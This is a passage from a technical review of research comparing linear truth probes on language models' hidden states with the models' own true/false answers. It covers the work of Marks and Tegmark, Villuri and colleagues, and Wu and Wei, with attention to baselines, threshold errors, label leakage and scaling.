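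Marks and Tegmark trained probes on only the two number datasets. On the 13B and 70B models, these probes were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations with every training method they used, including contrast-consistent search. A probe that tracked the size of numbers would not have worked on Spanish words, so this result is evidence that the models have a general truth direction.

A high probe score can still be misleading if the wording of the statements reveals the labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this with classifiers that used no language model, only weighted counts of the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in each statement. Only the accuracy a probe achieves beyond that of such a classifier can be evidence about the model.

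On seven of the eleven datasets, the floor was between 45% and 56%, so wording hardly helped. It was 62% on CommonClaim and 65% on Spanish translations. On the number comparisons it was 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than". A classifier can do this well without comparing the two numbers, since a statement that ends with "is larger than fifty-two" is usually true when all the numbers lie between 51 and 99. We therefore learn almost nothing about the model from a probe trained and tested on one of these two datasets.

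Wording helped much less when the classifier had to move to another dataset. The table sets Garg's floors beside the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for the mass-mean probe, all in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
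| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the first two rows, the probes close nearly all of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. For the translations, they close (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap. These probes must be using something the model adds to the text.

The last two rows show how badly a probe can do when it is trained on only one kind of statement. The negated cities repeat every city-country pair with the opposite label, so a classifier that memorizes pairs is wrong more often than right. The 70B probe does about as badly as the wording classifier, as we would expect if a were longer than t in that model. The larger model was no less prone to this failure than the smaller one. Training on cities together with their negations mainly improved accuracy on other negated statements, so models may also treat the truth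 of negations separately.

Garg's floors depend on the classifiers chosen. A better text classifier might raise them, but it would have to raise them a lot to cast doubt on the results in the first two rows.

Marks and Tegmark also subtracted each dataset's own average activation before applying a probe with no offset. This helps set the threshold, because when half the statements are true, it puts the cut-off roughly midway between the true and false ones. A single statement from an unknown source comes with no such average, and in the 2023 version Marks and Tegmark report that many of their training sets did not determine which offset would work best elsewhere. The 97% therefore measures how well the direction transfers, and a finished classifier could do worse.

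### Truth and probability pull apart under negation

True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a truth probe might be detecting probability rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this with their negated statements. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 on cities and 0.95 on Spanish translations. On the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. Ranking statements by probability would therefore work well on the affirmative statements but put most of the negated ones in the wrong order.

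Adding "not" to a sentence changes a language model's next-word probabilities only slightly. After "China is not a country in", the most probable next token for LLaMA-13B is "Asia". A similar problem occurs with numbers. The same model assigns a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

To see how a probability probe would behave, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of 10,000 texts that make no factual claim. LLaMA-13B wrote each text, and the last token was either the most probable one or the 100th most probable. Probes were trained to tell the two kinds apart. When used to classify statements as true or false, they did well on Spanish translations but scored below chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

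This control is imperfect because the probability of one final token in an arbitrary text differs from the probability of a whole statement. The transfer results are more direct evidence. On negated translations, where the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89, the probes trained on cities and negated cities were 96% and 99% accurate. A probe that tracked probability would have got most of these statements wrong.

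The probes could still be tracking something close to truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark point out that their statements are all simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also used models from only one family.

### A few-shot baseline without published figures

Marks and Tegmark also compared their probes with the models' own answers to few-shot prompts, scoring each statement by P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for the next token. Results varied so much with the prompt that they tried five prompts and kept the best. Setting the threshold so that half the statements counted as true raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

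Ranking statements by the difference between the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE can give a different order from ranking them by the true/false margin, which is the difference between the logarithms of those probabilities. If TRUE and FALSE have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 after one statement, and 0.30 and 0.05 after another, the first statement has the larger difference (0.40 against 0.25) but the smaller ratio (3 against 6), and so the smaller margin. The two orders agree if the model puts nearly all its probability on the two answers, as it often will after several examples.

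Most of these choices favour the output over the probe. The examples came from the dataset under test, which a transferred probe had never seen, and keeping the best of five prompts can only raise the score. Marks and Tegmark nevertheless call the baseline "surprisingly weak". In 2023, they concluded from its results that something other than truth was influencing the models' outputs, and in 2024 they moved it to the appendix. Both versions of the paper show the baseline's accuracy only in charts, so the best-known study of truth directions gives no exact figure for the gap between probe and output.

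The weakness may come partly from the prompts. The published sample prompt for the city statements contains five examples. Four are TRUE, and three of those correctly place Chinese cities in China. Moving the threshold corrects a general preference for TRUE, but not a preference specific to statements ending in "China". A better prompt might have narrowed the gap, but the published charts don't show by how much.

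### Adding the direction to a model's activations

A probe can be accurate without finding anything the model uses. To check, Marks and Tegmark changed the model's activations and observed how its answer changed. The prompt contained two labelled Spanish statements, one false and one true, followed by a new statement and "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the new statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

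Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a group of statements. The normalised effect for false statements is

(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Swapping the two groups in the formula gives the effect on true statements.

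| Trained on | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
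| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than, smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger than, smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

None of the truth directions were trained on Spanish translations, yet most had a large effect on the models' TRUE and FALSE answers about them. The answers therefore depend on activity along these directions. If the answers are less accurate than the probe, a lack of connection between the two can't explain the difference, but other influences on the answers could.

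Among the truth probes, the mass-mean direction had a larger effect than the logistic regression direction in 14 of the 16 comparisons. On the 13B model, its effect was larger by 0.48 on average, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on these statements. We would expect this from the two-feature example. On the 70B model, its effect was larger by only 0.04 on average, so the problem with logistic regression may be less serious there.

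In a related experiment in the 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-13B's activations at a single layer by different multiples of each direction to find which multiple worked best. Without a shift, D for false statements was −0.45. The mass-mean direction from cities raised it to 0.25 at 4 times its normal length, and the logistic regression direction raised it to 0.23 at 15 times.

Some results in the table are harder to explain. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but on the 13B model it cut the mass-mean effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. More accurate probes are evidently not always better at finding the direction the model uses.

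The last row is a bigger problem for the claim that the model's answers depend on truth rather than probability. On the 13B model, the mass-mean direction between probable and improbable text switched answers on false statements to "true" with an effect of 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 from "larger than". Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability on Spanish translations may explain this, but they list the result among their unanswered questions. They averaged the effects only over these affirmative translations, where pushes towards "probable" and "true" should lead to the same answer. The 70B model gives partial evidence that the two differ, because the probability direction had an effect of only 0.27 on true statements, compared with at least 0.89 for every truth direction. Repeating the experiment on the negated translations, where the correlation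 is −0.89, would be a much better test.

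## How much of the gap comes from how the output is read and from the probe's training labels?

Suppose a model's true/false margins are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 for three true statements and 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for three false ones. All six margins are above zero, so the model answers "true" every time and its accuracy is 50%. But every true statement has a higher margin than every false one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 1.75 instead of 0 would give 100% accuracy. A perfect probe would be 50 percentage points more accurate than this model's answers, but it would not separate true from false statements any better than the margins do.

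A new threshold can't correct mistakes in the ranking. If the statements with margins of 2.0 and 1.5 changed places, eight of the nine pairs of a true and a false statement would still be in the right order, giving an AUROC of 0.89. Even the best threshold would classify only five of the six statements correctly.

Villuri and colleagues measured both kinds of error in September 2026. For their smallest model, a misplaced threshold caused most of the gap in accuracy. They tested questions about logic and mazes, so the figures may not apply to factual statements.

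### A model that always answers "yes"

The logic questions use 30 patterns of deduction, each 8 to 16 steps long and applied to 20 topics. Each prompt contains the premises, a candidate conclusion and a YES-or-NO question about whether the conclusion follows from them. There are 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, and each invalid one was made by a single edit to a valid one. Most of the edits reverse the conclusion by adding or removing a negation, and the rest swap names or parts of the sentence.

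The main results cover three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The probe is a logistic regression trained on 29 of the patterns and tested on the remaining one, with each pattern left out in turn.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdict, free-form (accuracy, %) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Stated verdict, forced choice (accuracy, %) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Margin with a fitted threshold (accuracy, %) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
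| Probe (accuracy, %) | 89.8 | 95.0 | – |
| Margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

For the 0.6B model, Villuri and colleagues report scores of 0.500 for the model's answers, 0.887 for the margin and 0.964 for the probe, but the first is an accuracy and the other two are AUROCs. (The order is still right, because a constant answer also has an AUROC of 0.5 if ties count as half.) In accuracy, the model's answers score 50.0%, the margin with a fitted threshold scores 81.0%, and the probe scores 89.8%. The fitted threshold therefore closes 31.0 points of the 39.8-point gap between the model's answers and the probe, leaving 8.8. In AUROC, the gap between the margin and the probe is 0.076.

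*LUMOS* similarly mixes two measures. Its abstract compares 84% for how well a model's internals encode rare facts with 54% for how well the model's answers express them. The 84% is a probing score and the 54% is an accuracy, so the 30-point difference is not a probe-output gap.

The 4B model had no threshold problem, since fitting a threshold barely changed its accuracy. The probe beat the model's free-form answers by only 1.8 points. The model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe got 52 of those (63.4%) right. The probe made about 60 errors in all, so it must have missed about 30 questions that the model answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore remove 52 errors but introduce about 30.

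For the 8B model, the reply format caused the largest loss in accuracy. Forced choice was 9.5 points more accurate than free-form answers, mainly because 113 free-form replies contained no verdict. Comparing a probe only with free-form answers would count this difference as part of the probe's advantage.

### Three explanations for answers at chance level

If a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing the AUROCs of the margin and the probe:

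- Both are high. The model's output ranks the statements well, and the threshold is in the wrong place.
- The probe's is high and the margin's is near 0.5. The model has computed the verdict, but its output direction misses it. They call this concealment.
- Both are low. A linear probe can find nothing that the output lacks.

They tested this scheme on a second task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. The false positions are the correct endpoints of other paths, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether the claim is true, and a probe given only the claim had an AUROC of 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered "yes" every time. There was little signal to detect on paths of four to six steps, where the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581.

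On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a larger gap (0.118) than on the logic questions. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the margin had 43% of the probe's ranking ability, compared with 83% on the logic questions. The paper's conclusion that the verdict is mostly present in the output and only misclassified by the threshold therefore fits the logic questions much better than the short paths.

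Part of the probe's success on the logic questions also has little to do with logic. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. Some invalid conclusions are implausible on their own, and a probe trained on labels can learn to detect that. We don't know how much of the 0.076 gap comes from plausibility, but plausibility can't explain the gap on the ant's paths.

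### How well the output direction is aligned

The margin is u·h, where u is the difference between the model's weights for the two answer tokens. How well u separates the two groups depends on the distance between their averages along u and on the spread around those averages. With θ for the difference between the average activations and Σ for their covariance within each group, the separation in standard deviations is

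d′ = u·θ / √(uᵀΣu).

For the 0.6B model, d′ was 1.72 along the output direction and 2.28 along the probe's direction, so separation along the output direction was 75% of the probe's. For the 4B model, d′ was 3.74 along both directions.

If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2) and the best possible accuracy with one threshold is Φ(d′/2), where d′ is the separation and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For a separation of 1.72, these formulas give 0.89 and 81%, which match the measured AUROC and the accuracy after correction. The output direction therefore limits accuracy to 81%, whatever the threshold.

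The angle between u and θ is a poor guide to how well u separates the groups, because the best direction for classification is Σ⁻¹θ, as in the corrected mass-mean probe, and this can be far from θ. The cosine between u and θ rose from 0.19 to 0.26 with model size, which corresponds to angles of about 79 and 75 degrees. In the 4B model, the output direction separated the groups as well as the probe did, despite being nearly perpendicular to the difference in means.

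### Correcting the threshold with one number

The 0.6B model's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues corrected for this offset by choosing a threshold τ on 29 patterns and applying it to the remaining one. The threshold barely changed between patterns (2.93 ± 0.02).

| How the 0.6B model's verdict was obtained | Accuracy (%) | Gap to the probe's 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
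| Answer without examples | 50.0 | 39.8 |
| Threshold estimated from placeholder text | 55.9 | 33.9 |
| Threshold fitted to labels | 81.0 | 8.8 |
| Threshold at the median margin | 81.0 | 8.8 |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4 | 8.4 |
| Reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens before the answer | 90.2 | −0.4 |

The median works as well as the fitted threshold, although it uses no labels for individual questions. But it relies on half the conclusions being valid. If 90% of a set of statements were true, a threshold at the median would classify half of them as false and so get at least 40% of the set wrong.

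The four worked examples had nearly the same effect as the correction. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, but raised its AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.893. When the model reasoned before answering, it did better than any threshold could achieve and matched a probe that read its activations without any reasoning. Villuri and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens add computation, but did not test how.

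The size of the threshold error depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers tested five models from three families with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance. The AUROC of the margin varied much less between prompts than accuracy did. A gap measured against the stated verdict with a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model.

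A threshold fitted to one phrasing worked only partly on others. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar average margins and 63% to 75% when their average margins differed by two standard deviations.

The 0.6B model was already biased towards "yes" before its instruction training, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so training on human preferences did not create this bias.

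Threshold corrections did much less for the older models in the first experiments. In Burns and colleagues' study, moving the threshold closed only 4.4 points of the 20.9-point gap between zero-shot answers and logistic regression. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was 17 points ahead of few-shot prompting even with an adjusted threshold. In those experiments, how the outputs ranked the statements was a bigger problem than where the threshold was set.

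### Why the correction fails with arbitrary symbols

In the other 30 combinations, the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" if it was not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked nearly every valid conclusion below nearly every invalid one.

Moving the threshold doesn't help in such a case. If the true statements in our opening example had margins of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and the false ones 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, no threshold would get more than half of the six statements right. Calling a statement true when its margin is below 1.75, instead of above it, would get all six right. But finding out that the order is reversed takes at least a few labelled examples for each prompt.

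*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) suggests a possible explanation for this failure. It describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, in which the model first selects the content of an answer and then links it to a symbol. If an error occurred in the second stage, the hidden states would still encode the model's original judgment, but the output would express the opposite.

P(True) usually has lettered options, and a model may reverse which letter means true and which means false. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests a reversal, and a value near 0.5 could come from a reversal on only some of the questions. Researchers can check for this by swapping the letters or using "yes" and "no" instead before concluding that a probe has found something the output lacks.

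### Giving the output as many labels as the probe

A probe on hidden states with 4,096 entries has 4,097 numbers fitted to labels, while a corrected threshold has one. Correcting with a fitted scale, or temperature, also takes one number. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, divided by 2.5 to improve calibration. Rescaling doesn't change the order or signs of the margins, so the model in our opening example would still have an accuracy of 50%.

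Researchers can train the model itself to judge answers, so that its output benefits from labels as a probe does. The usual lightweight method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared the two approaches using the same labels. They used LLaMA-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and the chat versions of all three. Each model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, and the labels recorded whether its answers were correct. The first method trained a small neural network on the frozen model's last layer. The second added LoRA to this set-up. The third used LoRA to train the model to answer a question about whether its answer was correct, much like P(True).

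The test was MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. On multiple-choice questions, the frozen probe beat the untrained output measures. When the models had to write their own answers, the probe did worse than the output trained with LoRA, so the gap reversed when both had equal labels. A thousand labels were almost as useful as 20,000. The main scores appear only in charts, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

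The comparison favours the trained output in two ways. LoRA changes the hidden states, so the trained model may compute things that the original did not. The probe also read the last layer, where Azaria and Mitchell got their worst results on OPT. A probe on a middle layer might have come closer to the trained output.

Kapoor and colleagues also replaced the models' answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so a model could learn only which questions it tends to get wrong. LoRA training on this data matched the ordinary frozen probe, though it did much worse than LoRA training on the real answers. Classifiers trained on sentence representations from other models also did about as well as the probe. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from recognizing hard questions. That wouldn't help on Marks and Tegmark's city statements, where each city appears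 once in a true statement and once in a false one.

Careless labelling can itself create a gap. Villuri and colleagues first labelled model-written conclusions by matching keywords. Probes seemed to predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.856 on unfamiliar patterns, but ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format, reached 0.870. When two stronger language models labelled the conclusions more carefully, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and the text features beat the 4B model's probe by 12 to 13 points.

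### Later comparisons with equal labels

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, repeated the comparison on newer models with the same kind of training data. The table gives the average AUROC on MMLU for judging whether the model's answer is correct:

| Model and format | P(True) | P(True), fitted scale | Frozen probe, last layer | Output trained with LoRA |
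|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.492 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, multiple choice | 0.512 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.648 |
| Mistral Small 24B, multiple choice | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.498 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, multiple choice | 0.521 | 0.522 | 0.499 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, written answers | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.498 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, written answers | 0.526 | 0.565 | 0.499 | 0.693 |
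| Mistral Small 24B, written answers | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, written answers | 0.571 | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.563 |

Training the output appears to help in most cases. The frozen probe appears useless, but it may have failed to train. Its scores are suspiciously close to chance, and probes on two other layers did no better. Only 30% of Llama's written answers were correct, and the probe's accuracy on them was also 30%, as it would be if the probe labeled every answer correct. Kapoor and colleagues had found that similar probes did better than the untrained outputs on multiple-choice questions.

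Other baselines look doubtful too. Fitting a scale can't change AUROC, yet the AUROC of P(True) for Qwen2.5 14B went from 0.526 to 0.565, so something else must have differed between the two runs. LoRA training without a penalty for drifting from the original model scored near chance on Llama, but Kapoor and colleagues lost only 0.014 in AUROC by dropping such a penalty. All of these baselines come from researchers proposing a rival method, and they are weak evidence against probes.

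In the rival method, Khanmohammadi and colleagues kept the model frozen and pushed its last hidden state in the direction that made the chosen token less probable. They then trained a small classifier on 75 measurements of how the output changed. Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.83 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.66 to 0.71 on written answers. So a trained classifier can match or beat LoRA without changing the model. But many of the 75 measurements are the model's own output probabilities, so the result doesn't show that hidden states work better than outputs.

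*HARISSA* (2026) combines the two approaches by fine-tuning a model with LoRA on graded answers and then fitting logistic regression probes to the fine-tuned model's hidden states. This may catch errors well, but the probes don't measure what the original model's hidden states contained.

Putting a few labeled examples in the prompt is an easier way to narrow the difference in labels. With six examples, Haller and colleagues brought P(True) within 0.04 of the probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. For simple factual statements and a newer model, this leaves only a small gap that the probe's extra labels could explain.

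### Choosing the best layer after seeing the results

Choosing a probe's layer by its test results inflates the reported score because the highest score is partly due to luck. If five layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.2 standard errors too high. With 32 layers, it would be about 2.1 standard errors too high. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller.

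On the 245 sentences that OPT wrote, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 4 points higher at the best layer than at the layer their earlier results would have suggested. Luck could account for much of this difference, because with so few sentences the standard error of an accuracy of 64% is about 3 points.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports 67.8% accuracy at the best layer of DeepSeek-R1 for probes trained on MMLU and tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The standard error is more than 3 points. If the researchers chose the layer by its accuracy on these same questions, the true figure could be a point or more lower.

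Choosing the layer causes almost no inflation on larger sets. Villuri and colleagues chose it using only the 29 training patterns and got layer 18 for all 30 test patterns of the 0.6B model. They measured an inflation of at most 0.001, so almost all of the 0.076 gap remains after correcting for it.

### What shuffled labels can rule out

A probe with thousands of weights might succeed because it can learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, which they applied to grammar. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears. "Walk" might always count as a noun and "house" as a verb. The labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. The probe's selectivity is

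selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 70% on the control, its selectivity is 27 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy when identifying parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

Control tasks need some adaptation for truth probes, because words recur but each statement in a typical dataset appears only once. A probe trained on randomly labelled statements learns nothing that applies to new ones, so its test accuracy will be about 50% however much it has memorized. A closer equivalent to the original tasks would give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique, argues that even the original control tasks are unlike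 natural language, since the best model for them purely memorizes.

A more demanding control shuffles the labels but preserves a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control on probes that predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will help a model solve a task. States from some positions in the text help more often than others, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which keeps this shortcut available. The real probes' AUROC was still higher, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Villuri and colleagues also shuffled labels within each pattern of deduction and found that a result as good as the real probe's would occur by chance at most one time in a thousand.

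*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes too far for truth probes when it treats high selectivity (much better accuracy on real labels than on shuffled ones) as a sign that the hidden states encode the property in question. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to truth, but also their link to any wording that gives the answer away. A probe on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements could therefore be highly selective just by picking up on wording, since Garg found that word and letter counts alone classify 99% of them correctly.

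Villuri and colleagues compare their probe with predictions made without access to the hidden states. On the logic questions, word overlap between the conclusion and the premises had an AUROC of 0.759, the model's own margin had 0.887, and the probe had 0.964. Only the 0.077 difference between the probe and the margin requires reading the hidden states in a way the model doesn't already use to produce its output.

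## Does the gap shrink as models grow?

On Villuri and colleagues' logic questions, the probe's AUROC lead over the model's own margin fell from 0.077 for the 0.6B model to 0.009 for the 8B model. Probes and outputs both improve with size, so the gap narrows only where the output improves more. This may happen because larger models make better use of what their hidden states contain, or just because both scores are close to 1.

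### How much probes improve with size

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained truth probes on 20 base models from five open families, using between 32 and a million labelled statements. They built the statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each true statement, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", has a false twin that ends with the right answer for someone else, here "United States Marine Corps". The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party, and no relation occurs in both the training and the test data. The probes therefore had to judge kinds of fact for which they had seen no labels. (The wording still gives some answers away. A true given name often resembles the full name, and a classifier that saw only the text had an AUROC of 0.85 on that relation.)

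They measured each probe's error as

E = 1 − AUROC,

which is the share of true-false pairs that the probe puts in the wrong order.

They used two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on a single hidden state, like most of the probes discussed so far. The other, called CC++, reads every layer at every token and scores a text by its highest smoothed token score. With a million labels, the error of both followed a power law in model size:

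E(N) = A × N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions and A is the error at one billion. For CC++ on Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. Each doubling of the model multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or 0.86. The other families follow the same kind of curve at different rates:

| Family | Sizes tested | Error after each doubling, last-token probe | Error after each doubling, CC++ |
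|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, up to 9B | × 0.72 | × 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, up to 31B | × 0.73 | × 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, up to 72B | × 0.82 | × 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | 2, up to 32B | × 0.82 | × 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, up to 14B | × 0.96 | × 0.93 |

The rates for families with few sizes are uncertain. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only two neighbouring sizes of Qwen2.5, α for CC++ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and a negative α means the larger model had the higher error. The estimates stabilised only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest. Most studies of the probe-output gap cover a narrower range within each family.

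Part of the improvement probably comes from larger models having learned more facts. Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects, and if a model never learned where someone served, a probe can't recover that fact from it. Learning more facts should also improve the model's own answers, but Wu and Wei did not measure those, so their laws describe only the probes' performance.

### Small models need more labels

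Wu and Wei's second law describes how the error falls as the number of labels D grows. For CC++ it is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N),

where B is a constant for each family, about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. With no labels the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches the floor E(N). Because D is multiplied by √N, each label does more for a larger model. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.32 for the 7B model and 0.18 for the 72B model. With a million labels, it gives 0.095 and 0.058.

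The fit is only approximate, and the measured errors differ from the formula by 0.03 on average and by up to 0.115. The 72B model actually reached an error of 0.15 with only 790 labels. The formula needs an extra exponent for the last-token probe, whose error falls more gradually, but this probe shows the same dependence on model size even more strongly. To get halfway from chance to its floor, it needed about 1,800 labels on the 0.5B model, 99 on the 7B model and 15 on the 72B model.

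The number of labels can affect how the gap appears to change with model size. If researchers train every probe on the same few hundred statements, probes on small models will perform far below their best, while probes on large models will come close to theirs. The gap may then seem to widen with size, even if it would have been constant with enough labels.

### The ceiling effect

Suppose a probe has an error of 0.20 on a model with 1 billion parameters, while the model's output has an error of 0.30. If each doubling in model size multiplies the probe's error by 0.82, as in Qwen2.5, and the output's by an invented 0.86, the errors at 64 billion parameters will be 0.06 and 0.12. The gap in AUROC narrows from 0.10 to 0.06, but the relative gap widens, with the output misordering twice as many pairs as the probe, up from 1.5 times as many.

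The gap on Villuri and colleagues' logic questions narrows partly because of this ceiling effect. For the 0.6B model, the probe's AUROC of 0.964 and the margin's 0.887 fall short of a perfect 1 by 0.036 and 0.113, a ratio of about 3. For the 8B model, the AUROCs are 0.989 and 0.980, so the shortfalls are 0.011 and 0.020, a ratio of about 2. The output did catch up, but much less than the nearly ninefold fall in the raw gap suggests.

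Another way to correct for the ceiling is to compare scores on the logit scale, replacing each score s with log(s / (1 − s)). This stretches differences near 1, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.67. On this scale, the gap on the logic questions halves, from 1.23 to 0.61.

In another study, correcting for a ceiling on probe accuracy removes most of the evidence that the gap narrows. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about spelling, such as the last letter of a word. They compared the accuracy of a linear probe with that of the model's forced choice after three worked examples. On the last-letter task, the gap fell from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was −0.81. But the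 probes on the largest models were already 99% to 100% accurate, so almost any improvement in the models' answers would narrow the gap. On the logit scale, which stretches differences near 100%, the correlation was −0.31, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Acharya and colleagues had set a criterion in advance for claiming that the gap narrows, and this result did not meet it.

The gap may still have changed as models grew. The correlation remains negative, 16 related models are a small sample, and logits are unstable when a score is so close to 1 that it depends on a few errors. On the other tasks, the gap narrowed for word length, widened for naming the letter before a given letter, and stayed between about 0.10 and 0.15 for two counting tasks. None of these trends remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

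These are questions about spelling, which models handle unusually because they read tokens rather than letters. But the ceiling effect is arithmetic, so it applies equally to factual statements, and one of Wu and Wei's experiments on such statements seems to show it. The model's output comes from the last layer, but on all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 the best layer for the last-token probe was 64% to 80% of the way through the network. Using the best layer instead of the last cut the probe's error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model and by only 0.018 on the 72B model. Relative to the last layer's error, the reduction was roughly a quarter for both models, because the 72B model had much less error to begin with. The smaller absolute reduction therefore doesn't by itself show that large models lose less information about truth on the way to the output.

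The difference in accuracy shows how many mistakes a probe would catch in practice, and it will be small when accuracy is high. Testing whether larger models express a greater share of the information in their hidden states requires the ratio or the logit scale.

### Multiple-choice questions

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compares the option a linear probe picks with the option the model chooses, and calls the difference the knowledge-prediction gap. The probe, trained with the correct answers as labels, uses the model's hidden states just before it answers to pick one of three or four options.

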